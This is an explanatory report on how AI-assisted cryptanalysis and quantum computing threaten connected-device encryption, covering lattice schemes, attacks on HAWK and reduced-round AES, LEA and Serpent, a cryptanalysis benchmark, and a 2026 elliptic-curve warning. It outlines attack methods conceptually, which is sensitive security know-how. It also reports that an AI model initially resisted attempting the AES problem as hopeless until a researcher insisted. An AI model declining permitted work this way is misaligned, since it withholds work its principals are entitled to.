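AI is helping to lower these requirements. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program checked and scored them. One result was a method that needs fewer quantum resources for modular inversion, a kind of division that accounts for much of the computation in attacking an elliptic curve. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer estimate for secp256k1 of about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, just over half of Google's lower gate count.

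A highly capable AI attacker might find designs that need even fewer resources, but someone would still have to build the machine. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists IBM's 1,121-qubit Condor and Atom Computing's 1,180-qubit array as the largest machines. Google estimates that an attack would need about 400 times as many qubits. For error correction, the review lists Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, which operates below the error threshold, and demonstrations of 48 logical qubits by the company Quantinuum and up to 96 by a team from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra.

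An attack would require increasing the number of logical qubits from 96 to 1,200 and keeping them reliable for long enough. Guang and colleagues' baseline attack uses 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. Multiplying these gives about 57 billion opportunities for an error, and one error can spoil the result. The error rate for each opportunity must therefore be far below one in 57 billion.

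Cain and colleagues report that atom experiments have carried out error-corrected computation with up to 500 physical qubits, compared with the 10,000 in the smallest design. Physicists have trapped as many as 6,100 atoms in one array, but the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) pointed out that this experiment was not a quantum computer, because it had no error correction and no entanglement (the quantum link between qubits that such computations need).

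Experts disagree about when a code-breaking quantum computer will exist. *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) reports that Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had heard from leading hardware researchers that one should be possible by around 2029. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain companies, says one is highly unlikely in the 2020s. Valsorda argues that people responsible for security should prepare for 2030 unless they are certain that no such machine will exist by then.

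### Recording traffic now and decrypting it later

An attacker can record a camera's encrypted traffic now and keep it until a large enough quantum computer can recover the session keys from the handshake. Updating the camera in the meantime protects only its new traffic. Storage is cheap, but each connection has to be broken separately, so an attacker with a slow quantum computer would have to choose which recordings to work on.

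Much of what connected devices send is worthless within minutes. A six-digit login code expires, a session token usually does so within days or months, and few people will care in 2036 that a washing machine finished its cycle in 2026. Some data remains sensitive for much longer:

- Video and audio from inside a home, especially from bedrooms or of children
- Medical readings from a glucose monitor, a heart monitor or a watch
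- A phone's or car's location history, which can reveal a person's relationships, religion or visits to a clinic
- Fingerprint or face data, if a device sends it anywhere, because people cannot change it
- Passwords and device keys that the owner or manufacturer never replaces

An AI system would also make such recordings more useful, because it could search years of decrypted video for a particular face or conversation. A weakness in elliptic curves that can be exploited without a quantum computer could expose the same recordings sooner.

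Digital signatures are different, because forging one in 2036 doesn't let anyone log in to a camera in 2026. An attacker needs to forge a signature while devices still accept the key, but some keys remain in use for years. If a car's hardware accepts only firmware signed with one elliptic-curve key, even a quantum computer that takes three years to find that key could be useful. The attacker could then sign malicious firmware for every car that accepts that key.

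### How ML-KEM and ML-DSA work

ML-KEM, the main post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, hides a secret in linear equations that each contain a small random error. Linear equations without errors are easy to solve, even with hundreds of unknowns. When there are errors, the usual method of combining equations also combines the errors until they swamp the answer. Cryptographers call the problem of solving these equations learning with errors.

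A toy version with single numbers shows how two devices can use it. All results are remainders after division by 101. The camera picks a small secret, 3, and a small error, 1. It publishes a random number, 37, together with 37 × 3 + 1, which leaves 11. The server wants to send one secret bit, which it represents as 0 or 50. It picks its own small secret, 2, and small errors, 1 and −1. To send a 1, it transmits two numbers:

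37 × 2 + 1 = 75

11 × 2 − 1 + 50 = 71

The camera multiplies the first number by its secret and subtracts the result from the second, which gives 71 − 3 × 75 = −154. Adding 202, a multiple of 101, gives 48. This is much closer to 50 than to 0 or 101, so the bit was 1. The errors shifted the answer by only 2. An eavesdropper sees 37, 11, 75 and 71, but neither device's secret.

An eavesdropper could break the toy version by trying every secret. In real ML-KEM, the secret consists of 512, 768 or 1,024 small numbers, which are the coefficients of two, three or four polynomials with 256 coefficients each. The server sends 256 random bits in this way, and both sides derive the session keys from them. Finding the secret amounts to finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has found a repeating pattern in this problem that would let Shor's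 algorithm recover the secret.

ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, uses the same kind of equations. The signer has a secret s with small coefficients and publishes a random grid of polynomials A along with t = As + e, where e is a small error. To sign a message, the signer picks a random value y, rounds Ay and hashes it with the message to get a challenge c. The signature contains c and z = y + cs. If z is too large, it could leak information about s, so the signer throws it away and tries again. The verifier computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − ce. Since ce is small, this rounds to the same value as Ay, so the verifier recomputes the challenge and checks that it matches c. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to find a small enough z without knowing s, which is again a hard lattice problem.

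Both standards use structured lattices, in which one polynomial represents a 256 × 256 table of numbers. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster, which matters for a cheap camera. But attackers might exploit the regularity it creates.

Partly for this reason, many systems use a hybrid. The camera and server run ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange side by side and derive their session key from both results. An attacker who breaks the curve with a quantum computer, or ML-KEM with an ordinary attack, still has to break the other to read the traffic. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually in a hybrid.

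Cryptographers disagree about whether hybrids are always worth using. Valsorda considers them easy enough for key exchange but would use ML-DSA alone for signatures, because combining two kinds of signature adds complexity and delays deployment. In the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objects to giving up a safeguard that adds little overhead and is already widely deployed. He also quotes the official security analysis of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, according to which the best known attacks did not use the lattice's structure.

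### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack that does use this structure, in one of four papers about lattice cryptography. An internal research version of its AI model Claude found the results, and Anthropic released computer-checked proofs with them. Rumours that AI had broken RSA had circulated for about two weeks, but the papers are not about RSA.

The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain versions of the problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, explained the results in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Some of the panel's members had seen the work two weeks earlier. The panel wrote that some of the findings strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured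 lattices, and that Anthropic had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system.

The new algorithm matters because its running time grows more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Let n be the number of coefficients in each polynomial and k the number of polynomials in the secret. For a fixed k, the running time is n^O(log n) rather than exponential in n. If n rises from 256 to 1,024, the exponent in 2^n quadruples, while the exponent in 2^((log₂ n)²), which equals n^(log₂ n), rises only from 64 to 100. These figures illustrate the rate of growth, but they are not estimates of how much computation the attack would need, because they leave out the large constants and the effect of k.

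The review group estimated that the new attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, trying every 128-bit AES key takes 2^128 trials. The older attacks on the two standards are also impractical, but they would take vastly fewer operations than the new one. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and add security by increasing k, so they never reach the very large n at which the new algorithm would have an advantage.

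In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises companies that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed replacement would be a greater risk. The review group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources.

Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The first version of an attack is rarely the best, and the review group expects improvements soon. Nobody knows whether these will reduce the computation an attack needs at the sizes in use. A gap of hundreds of powers of two is very large, but estimates of the resources needed to break RSA also fell a great deal once researchers worked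 on them, and AI can now do much of that work.

Other recent results have improved the theory of lattice attacks without making them practical. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, September 2026) proves that an ordinary computer can solve some unstructured versions of learning with errors in slightly less than exponential time. The exponent is proportional to n divided by ln ln n, and ln ln n is only about 1.9 when n is 1,000. Hu notes that the analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM.

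If a practical quantum attack on structured lattices appears, attackers could use it on ML-KEM traffic they are recording today. The usual hybrid would not protect this traffic, because the same quantum computer could also break its elliptic curve. The review group therefore recommends using the highest security level a device can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematical problems, and standardising more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

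## Mathematical weaknesses that AI has found in ciphers

In July 2026, four months before it published the lattice papers, Anthropic released attacks that an earlier model had found on a signature scheme and on weakened versions of several ciphers. Such work is called cryptanalysis, the search for features of a design that let an attacker defeat it with less effort than brute force. The attacks affect no product in use, but some of them are real advances, and some of the designs resisted attack much better than others.

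### Why researchers attack weakened ciphers

AES-128 encrypts a 16-byte block in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, mixes them in groups of four (except in the last round) and combines the result with key material. A change to one input byte affects four bytes after one round and all 16 after two.

The best known attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 is only about four times faster than brute force. Cryptanalysts learn more by removing rounds until an attack works, then adding them back to see how quickly the number of steps grows. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps. The rounds that nobody can attack are called the cipher's security margin.

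Cryptanalysts count an attack as a success if it takes fewer steps than brute force, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack on a 128-bit cipher that takes 2^99 steps is about 500 million times faster than trying every key. At 10^18 steps a second, it would still take 20,000 years.

Many attacks also assume that the attacker can choose texts, have the victim's device encrypt them under its secret key and see the results. A camera would not normally encrypt texts chosen by a stranger, let alone trillions of them. Designers still want their ciphers to withstand such attacks, because a cipher that does will also withstand weaker attackers.

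### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026, it became one of nine candidates in the third round of a US competition for additional signature standards (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's private keys.

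A HAWK private key is a set of vectors that generates a lattice with points at whole-number steps along perpendicular axes. The public key gives the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions relative to the axes. An attacker has to work out those directions to forge signatures.

The entries of the vectors are polynomials in a symbol ζ that obeys the rule ζ^n = −1, where n is 256 in the smallest version. Because n is even, −ζ obeys the same rule:

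(−ζ)^n = ζ^n = −1

Replacing ζ with −ζ everywhere therefore leaves the arithmetic intact. It turns 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ², for example, into 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe how the attack uses this symmetry:

1. Call the private key B and its mirror image under the symmetry τ(B). The matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B) records how the two differ. The attacker knows neither B nor V.
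2. V satisfies a set of linear equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original, and V is one of its n + 2 shortest vectors.
3. The attacker searches for these shortest vectors, recognises V by checking which entries are odd and even, and computes a working private key from it.

Searching for short vectors takes most of the computation. By a common estimate, one search in dimension d takes about 2^(0.292d) operations. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduces d from 211 to 129, which lowers the estimate for one search from 2^62 to 2^38 operations. Anthropic's announcement gives the reduction as 2^64 to 2^38. Straznickas and Weis used the attack to recover the private keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server.

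HAWK-256 exists only as a challenge for cryptanalysts. For HAWK-512, which was meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108, and a less rigorous estimate puts it at about 2^81. At 10^18 operations a second, 2^108 operations would take ten million years and 2^81 would take four weeks. Both figures leave out the time needed to move data in and out of memory, so a real attack would take longer.

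HAWK's designers could have restored its security by roughly doubling the key size, but small keys were one of its main attractions. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June.

Human researchers had already done much of the groundwork. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that knowing a suitable symmetry would halve the scheme's bits of security, but nobody had found one that an attacker could use. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

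Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of Mythos worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The person running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. They mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

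### The attack on seven rounds of AES

The AES result improves an attack from 2013, which splits seven rounds into four inner rounds and three outer ones. The attacker builds a huge table of the ways the inner rounds can transform a family of 256 related inputs. The attacker then obtains the encryptions of 2^105 chosen texts, guesses the key bytes needed to undo the outer rounds, and looks up the result in the table. If it is there, the guess is probably right.

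One of the guessed bytes is separated from the table by a single S-box. The S-box follows a formula: it takes the reciprocal of a byte, in a number system with 256 elements, and then applies a simple linear step and adds a constant. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, show that a value d from the table and the matching value g, which the attacker computes from the encrypted texts, are therefore related by

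g = s²/d + s

Here s is an unknown byte, and addition in this number system is the same as subtraction. The byte s is the same for all 255 pairs of values in the family. Adding two of the equations cancels the final s, and dividing one such sum by another cancels s²:

(g₁ + g₂) / (g₃ + g₄) = (1/d₁ + 1/d₂) / (1/d₃ + 1/d₄)

The attacker can compute both sides without knowing s. Mythos combined quantities like these into a fingerprint that is the same whatever order the values are in. The attacker can look up this fingerprint once instead of trying all 256 values of the key byte. Mythos called the method a Möbius bridge, after the mathematical name for this type of formula.

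The attack is 200 to 800 times faster, rather than exactly 256 times, because computing the fingerprint takes extra work and Mythos found further shortcuts. The figure also depends on how one counts the operations. The running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 AES encryptions, with a 63% chance of success.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen texts, all encrypted with the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that transferring them at a terabyte a second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini also give a version that needs less data but more memory. Its largest requirement is 2^96.3, compared with 2^99 for the equivalent version of the 2013 attack, an overall improvement of about a factor of six.

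Mythos initially resisted working on AES, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher replied that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible, and later refused to let it switch to an easier cipher. The prompts that Anthropic published contain no mathematical hints. Mythos found the bridge after working on the seven-round version for three days, and refined the attack over the next few days. The cost was again about $100,000.

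Checking the result took much longer, with two researchers needing nearly a month to become confident in it, because nobody can run the full attack. They ran the complete method on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. On full-size seven-round AES, they recovered all 50 of their test keys, but they had to supply the results of the two steps that no computer could carry out.

The academic cryptographers Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) also exploit the reciprocal in the S-box to improve the same 2013 attack, reducing both the time and the memory it needs. They write that their work does not threaten full AES either. They submitted their paper, *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, on 29 July, one day after Anthropic's announcement, so the two groups probably had the idea independently.

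### Practical attacks on LEA and Serpent

Mythos made much more progress against LEA, the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm, an international standard cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds was theoretical. Anthropic reports that Mythos's attack on those 13 rounds recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer, using fewer than 2^30 texts. At 16 bytes each, that is at most 17 gigabytes of data.

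Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that chose AES. These two attacks are easier to trust than the AES result because anyone with the code can pick a random key and see whether the attack finds it. Anthropic had not yet worked out exactly how many texts the LEA attack needs, or how well it extends to 14 rounds, when it announced the attacks.

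| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 chosen texts, 2^99 work | 2^105 chosen texts, 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 work |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of texts, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 texts, under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 pairs of texts, 2^90 decryptions | Practical recovery of the full key |

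Full LEA and full Serpent remain unbroken. Anthropic also reported gains of less than a factor of ten against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

### How models score on CryptanalysisBench

Anthropic and several universities built CryptanalysisBench to measure more systematically how well AI models find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Each of its 191 tasks is based on one cipher, hash function or public-key scheme, most of them from past NIST competitions. The model receives the scheme's source code and can query a separate program that holds the secret key. It has to write an attack that recovers the key, forges a message or breaks the scheme in another defined way. The benchmark then runs the attack against new keys and gives credit only if it works.

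Practical attacks were already known for 49 of the schemes. For nearly all of the other 142, the team had found no published practical attack, so they tested each at full strength and in three weakened versions. The scores below are from July 2026. Except in the last row, each model had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt.

| Model | Schemes with known attacks | Other schemes, easiest version | Other schemes, hardest weakened version | Other schemes, full strength |
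|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 22% | 7% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 86% | 36% | 17% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 96% | 49% | 23% | 16% |

Progress had been fast. Of the 49 schemes with known attacks, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke only nine, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none. The extra time mainly helped Mythos 5 finish attacks it had already worked out. Stronger models have appeared since July, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

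With the two-hour limit, the five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength, but only two of these, SpoC and KINDI, had real flaws in their design. The models broke ten of the others by exploiting bugs in the sample code and two by exploiting gaps in the written specification.

SpoC, an encryption design for small devices, lost in a NIST competition. It normally scrambles its starting state, which contains the key, before it processes any data, but one version skips this step if the message is empty. By comparing the encryption of an empty message with that of a one-block message, an attacker can learn the whole internal state and reverse the scrambling to get the key. Two Claude models found this attack independently, and as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had published it before. KINDI, a post-quantum scheme, came with a proof that it was safe against a certain kind of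 attack. Mythos 5 found an error in the proof and used the error to recover the key.

Some of the models' other successes may come from recalling known attacks, since these are in the published literature. Fluri and colleagues tested this on a signature scheme called AIMer, using an attack published after the models' training data ended. The published method can recover the secret from 11 sets of data. No model reproduced it, but two models recovered the secret from 25 sets with a simpler method that is not in the paper.

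### Attacks by other groups

Other people got similar results with other models. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes a separate attack on HAWK that Hengyi Luo attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, working with little human guidance. A preprint describing the attack appeared on 17 July, before Anthropic's announcement. The attack is weaker than the Mythos attack because its hardest search takes place in dimension 3n/4 + 1 instead of n/2 + 1 (385 instead of 257 for HAWK-512). In the same month, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen reported AI-assisted attacks that recovered previously unsolved challenge keys for McEliece, a public-key method based on error-correcting codes.

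In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) propose an attack. If four unproven assumptions hold, the computation it requires would grow only as a fixed power of the key size, so larger keys would not have protected HAWK.

In November, the Chinese AI company MiniMax published a post about using an unreleased model for practical cryptanalysis. On 2 December, Meta reported that AI had helped its researchers extend a statistical test of the cipher AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four. According to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), the test needs 65,536 encryptions, and Meta found no weakness in the full cipher. Anthropic's lattice papers and the elliptic-curve findings behind the US government's December warning concern public-key methods, not ciphers such as AES.

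### Why refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not break AES

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The solver has to find values that satisfy every condition. The hypothesis was that in the worst case this takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so doubling the number of variables roughly squares the work.

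OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the accompanying computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

An attacker can write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem. The variables stand for the bits of the key and the bits AES computes while encrypting, and the conditions describe how each bit follows from others. An attacker who knows one text and its encryption can fill in the bits of both, and the solution then reveals the key. A fast enough method for 3-SAT would therefore break AES.

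But "faster than exponential" does not mean fast enough. Ten rounds of AES-128 use 160 S-boxes, and each takes more than 100 logic gates, so the puzzle has well over 10,000 variables. Suppose, generously to the attacker, that n is 10,000 and that a new algorithm takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. This running time is an illustration, not that of either published algorithm. Since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, the exponent is

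10,000 / 13.3 ≈ 753

The attack would take about 2^753 steps, compared with 2^128 for brute force. Brute force is faster because it only has to try values for the 128 key bits, which determine all the other variables, while the general method's running time depends on every variable in the puzzle.

A much better algorithm could change this comparison. If its running time were 2^√n, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps. That is fewer steps than brute force, but it would still take 40,000 years at 10^18 steps a second. So the refutation does not prove that AES is safe from 3-SAT methods. Cryptographers would have to check how many steps any new algorithm would take on a problem of AES's actual size.

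Whether P equals NP, a more famous question about the same kind of problem, remains open. If P equals NP, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, the number of variables. If that algorithm took n³ steps, a problem with 10,000 variables would take 10^12 steps, which is easy for an ordinary computer, and AES would be useless. AES would be unaffected if the algorithm took n^50 steps, because the same problem would then take 10^200.

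### AES compared with little-studied ciphers

Confidence in AES comes from the failure of many skilled people to break it in more than 25 years, not from the Exponential Time Hypothesis or any proof that it is hard to break. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the most significant part of the July result may be that Mythos found nothing stronger. The model sped up a seven-round attack but did not extend it to an eighth round. To threaten AES-128 in practice, an attacker would have to extend the attack by three rounds and remove the need for 2^105 chosen texts.

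Green gives a reason to expect AES to hold up better than public-key methods. The designers of a symmetric cipher can make its structure as messy as they like, as long as the cipher runs quickly. A public-key method needs a mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the private key's owner, and such problems have a lot of structure for an attacker to explore. The attack on HAWK succeeded by exploiting a symmetry of this kind. The AES S-box also has a neat formula, but the mixing between rounds destroys most of the pattern. Nasr and Carlini explain that this is why the bridge cannot remove a second key byte.

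AES has survived its strongest publicly known test, but that test was small. It involved one model, about a week of work and $100,000, and a government or company could spend thousands of times as much. Anyone who found a serious weakness might keep it secret, but no public evidence suggests that anyone is close to finding one.

Little-studied ciphers are a greater concern. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that the real danger is in proprietary ciphers, lightweight ciphers in embedded devices and encryption that manufacturers designed themselves, many of which remain unbroken only because no expert has tried to break them. Anthropic also expects AI to find weaknesses in ciphers that have had too little scrutiny.

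The LEA result supports this view. The same model that improved an attack on AES by a factor of a few hundred turned an impossible attack on LEA into one that runs in under an hour. LEA is a published standard that cryptanalysts had studied, whereas a camera maker's private cipher may never have had an outside review. Keeping the design secret would not help much, since an attacker can find it in the firmware of an identical camera.

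Even so, nobody has shown that AI can break the full version of a cipher in a device on sale today. LEA has 11 more rounds than the attack covers, and SpoC never became a standard. Many connected devices also use TLS, whose current version encrypts data with AES or ChaCha20, both well-studied ciphers. Devices whose makers chose a different cipher are most at risk. Spending $100,000 to break such a cipher would rarely be worthwhile for spying on one household, but the attacker pays only once and can then use the attack on every device that relies on the cipher.

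## The December 2026 warning about elliptic-curve cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use. The findings probably concern elliptic curves, which most connected devices use to agree on keys or check signatures. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms or published the method, so much of what people believe about the findings comes from anonymous sources or inference.

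### Why breaking a 256-bit curve should take 2^128 steps

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Adding two points means drawing a straight line through them, finding the third place where the line meets the curve, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis. Cryptographers use the same formulas but keep only remainders after division by a prime number, so every coordinate is a whole number smaller than that prime.

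With the prime 17 and the starting point G = (5, 1), the first seven multiples of G are

(5, 1), (6, 3), (10, 6), (3, 1), (9, 16), (16, 13), (0, 6)

The full cycle has 19 entries, with no obvious pattern in the points. Finding the number a from the point aG is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. On this tiny curve, anyone can look up the answer in a list, but P-256 has about 2^256 points, which is far too many to list.

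A camera can compute aG quickly from its secret number a. It doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds the points that sum to aG. For a 256-bit number, this takes at most about 500 steps. The attacker cannot do the same because they don't know which points to add.

The best published attack on a well-chosen curve looks for coincidences. Suppose the camera's public value is Q = (0, 6). The attacker adds random multiples of G and Q, and two of the sums turn out to be the same point:

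2G + 3Q = (3, 1)

9G + 2Q = (3, 1)

Subtracting 2G + 2Q from both sums leaves Q = 7G, so the secret number is 7.

Such coincidences appear surprisingly early, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. On a curve with N points, the attacker needs about 1.25√N sums on average, which is about 2^128 for P-256. In 1978, John Pollard found a way to find them without storing all the points, and later researchers showed how to divide the work among many machines.

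In 1997, Victor Shoup proved that no method that only adds points and compares the results can do substantially better. A faster attack has to exploit something particular about the curve. Mathematicians know some curves that allow this, such as those on which the number of points equals the prime, and the standards exclude them. But nobody has proved that P-256 or Curve25519 has no such weakness. As AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains, public-key encryption in general rests on the unproven assumption that some calculations are easier to do than to undo.

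### What the companies and governments have confirmed

In its warning, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It described the AI companies' discoveries, together with quantum computing, as a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions.

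Late that night, eight companies backed the call to adopt post-quantum encryption: Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then confirmed that the discovery was real. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The agency did not bring forward its own timetable, under which organisations with high-value data or critical systems should finish their most important changes by January 2031.

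On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

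The companies did not say which algorithms are affected or how much weaker they are. But both are bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They know the details, so this expensive decision is better evidence that the problem is serious than any of the carefully worded statements.

### What the press has reported

The New York Times reported on 7 December that the weakness was in elliptic-curve cryptography. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), which quotes the news site Decrypt's summary of the article, Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. People familiar with the matter described "a serious mathematical attack", and some said it was not merely theoretical and did not need a quantum computer. The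 newspaper could not determine how severe it was, and the companies referred its questions to their joint statement.

One of the newspaper's sources said that the problem appeared to affect only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*, repeats this as an established limit, but it comes from one anonymous person. The "weaker version" could include P-256, which most connected devices use and which is weaker than the larger curve P-384, or it could mean only curves that few devices still use.

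*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a milder account. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the New York Times report if the weakness greatly reduces the computing power needed for an attack but still leaves that requirement very high. Whitehouse told reporters on 4 December that there was no current concern about cybercriminals using AI to carry out an attack, which would remain "the domain of national security".

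As of 8 December, no company or government had publicly confirmed that the weakness is in elliptic curves.

### Whether P-256 and Curve25519 are affected

Valsorda concluded from the list of algorithms in the NSA's technical advisory that these two curves are likely broken or much weaker than expected. The NSA asks operators to look for EdDSA, a kind of signature usually based on Curve25519, and for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which mostly relies on groups of about 2^256 points, but not RSA with current key sizes.

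Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned none. The NSA now accepted a common hybrid that it had previously advised against, which he took as a sign of haste. To explain the phrase "immediate and widespread", he suggested that an attack might already be possible but so expensive that few organisations could afford it.

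Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the advisory to include them whether or not there was a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly noted that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago.

Hurst suspects a simpler reason for the urgency: AI is getting better at mathematics, and officials know how slowly government systems change. US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing their entries in the internet's address system, and some federal domains still lack these signatures. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, which is that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

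Hurst's objection makes the absence of P-256 from the approved list weak evidence by itself. But the objection does not fully explain why the NSA still permits 2,048-bit RSA keys for old equipment. By the usual estimates, such a key provides about 112 bits of security and P-256 provides 128, so P-256 would be the stronger fallback if the published attacks were the only ones. Still, the NSA may allow these keys simply because so much old equipment depends on RSA.

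Later evidence favours Valsorda. Hurst wrote on 2 December, when it was still possible that the lattice papers had prompted the warning. The companies have since ruled that out, and the New York Times has reported the kind of attack that Valsorda inferred.

There is also some evidence about P-256 in particular. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a post in which Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier did not know the details, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. On 3 December, Google's Chrome team announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. Google might only be taking precautions, but it is working closely enough with the government that its decision is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess.

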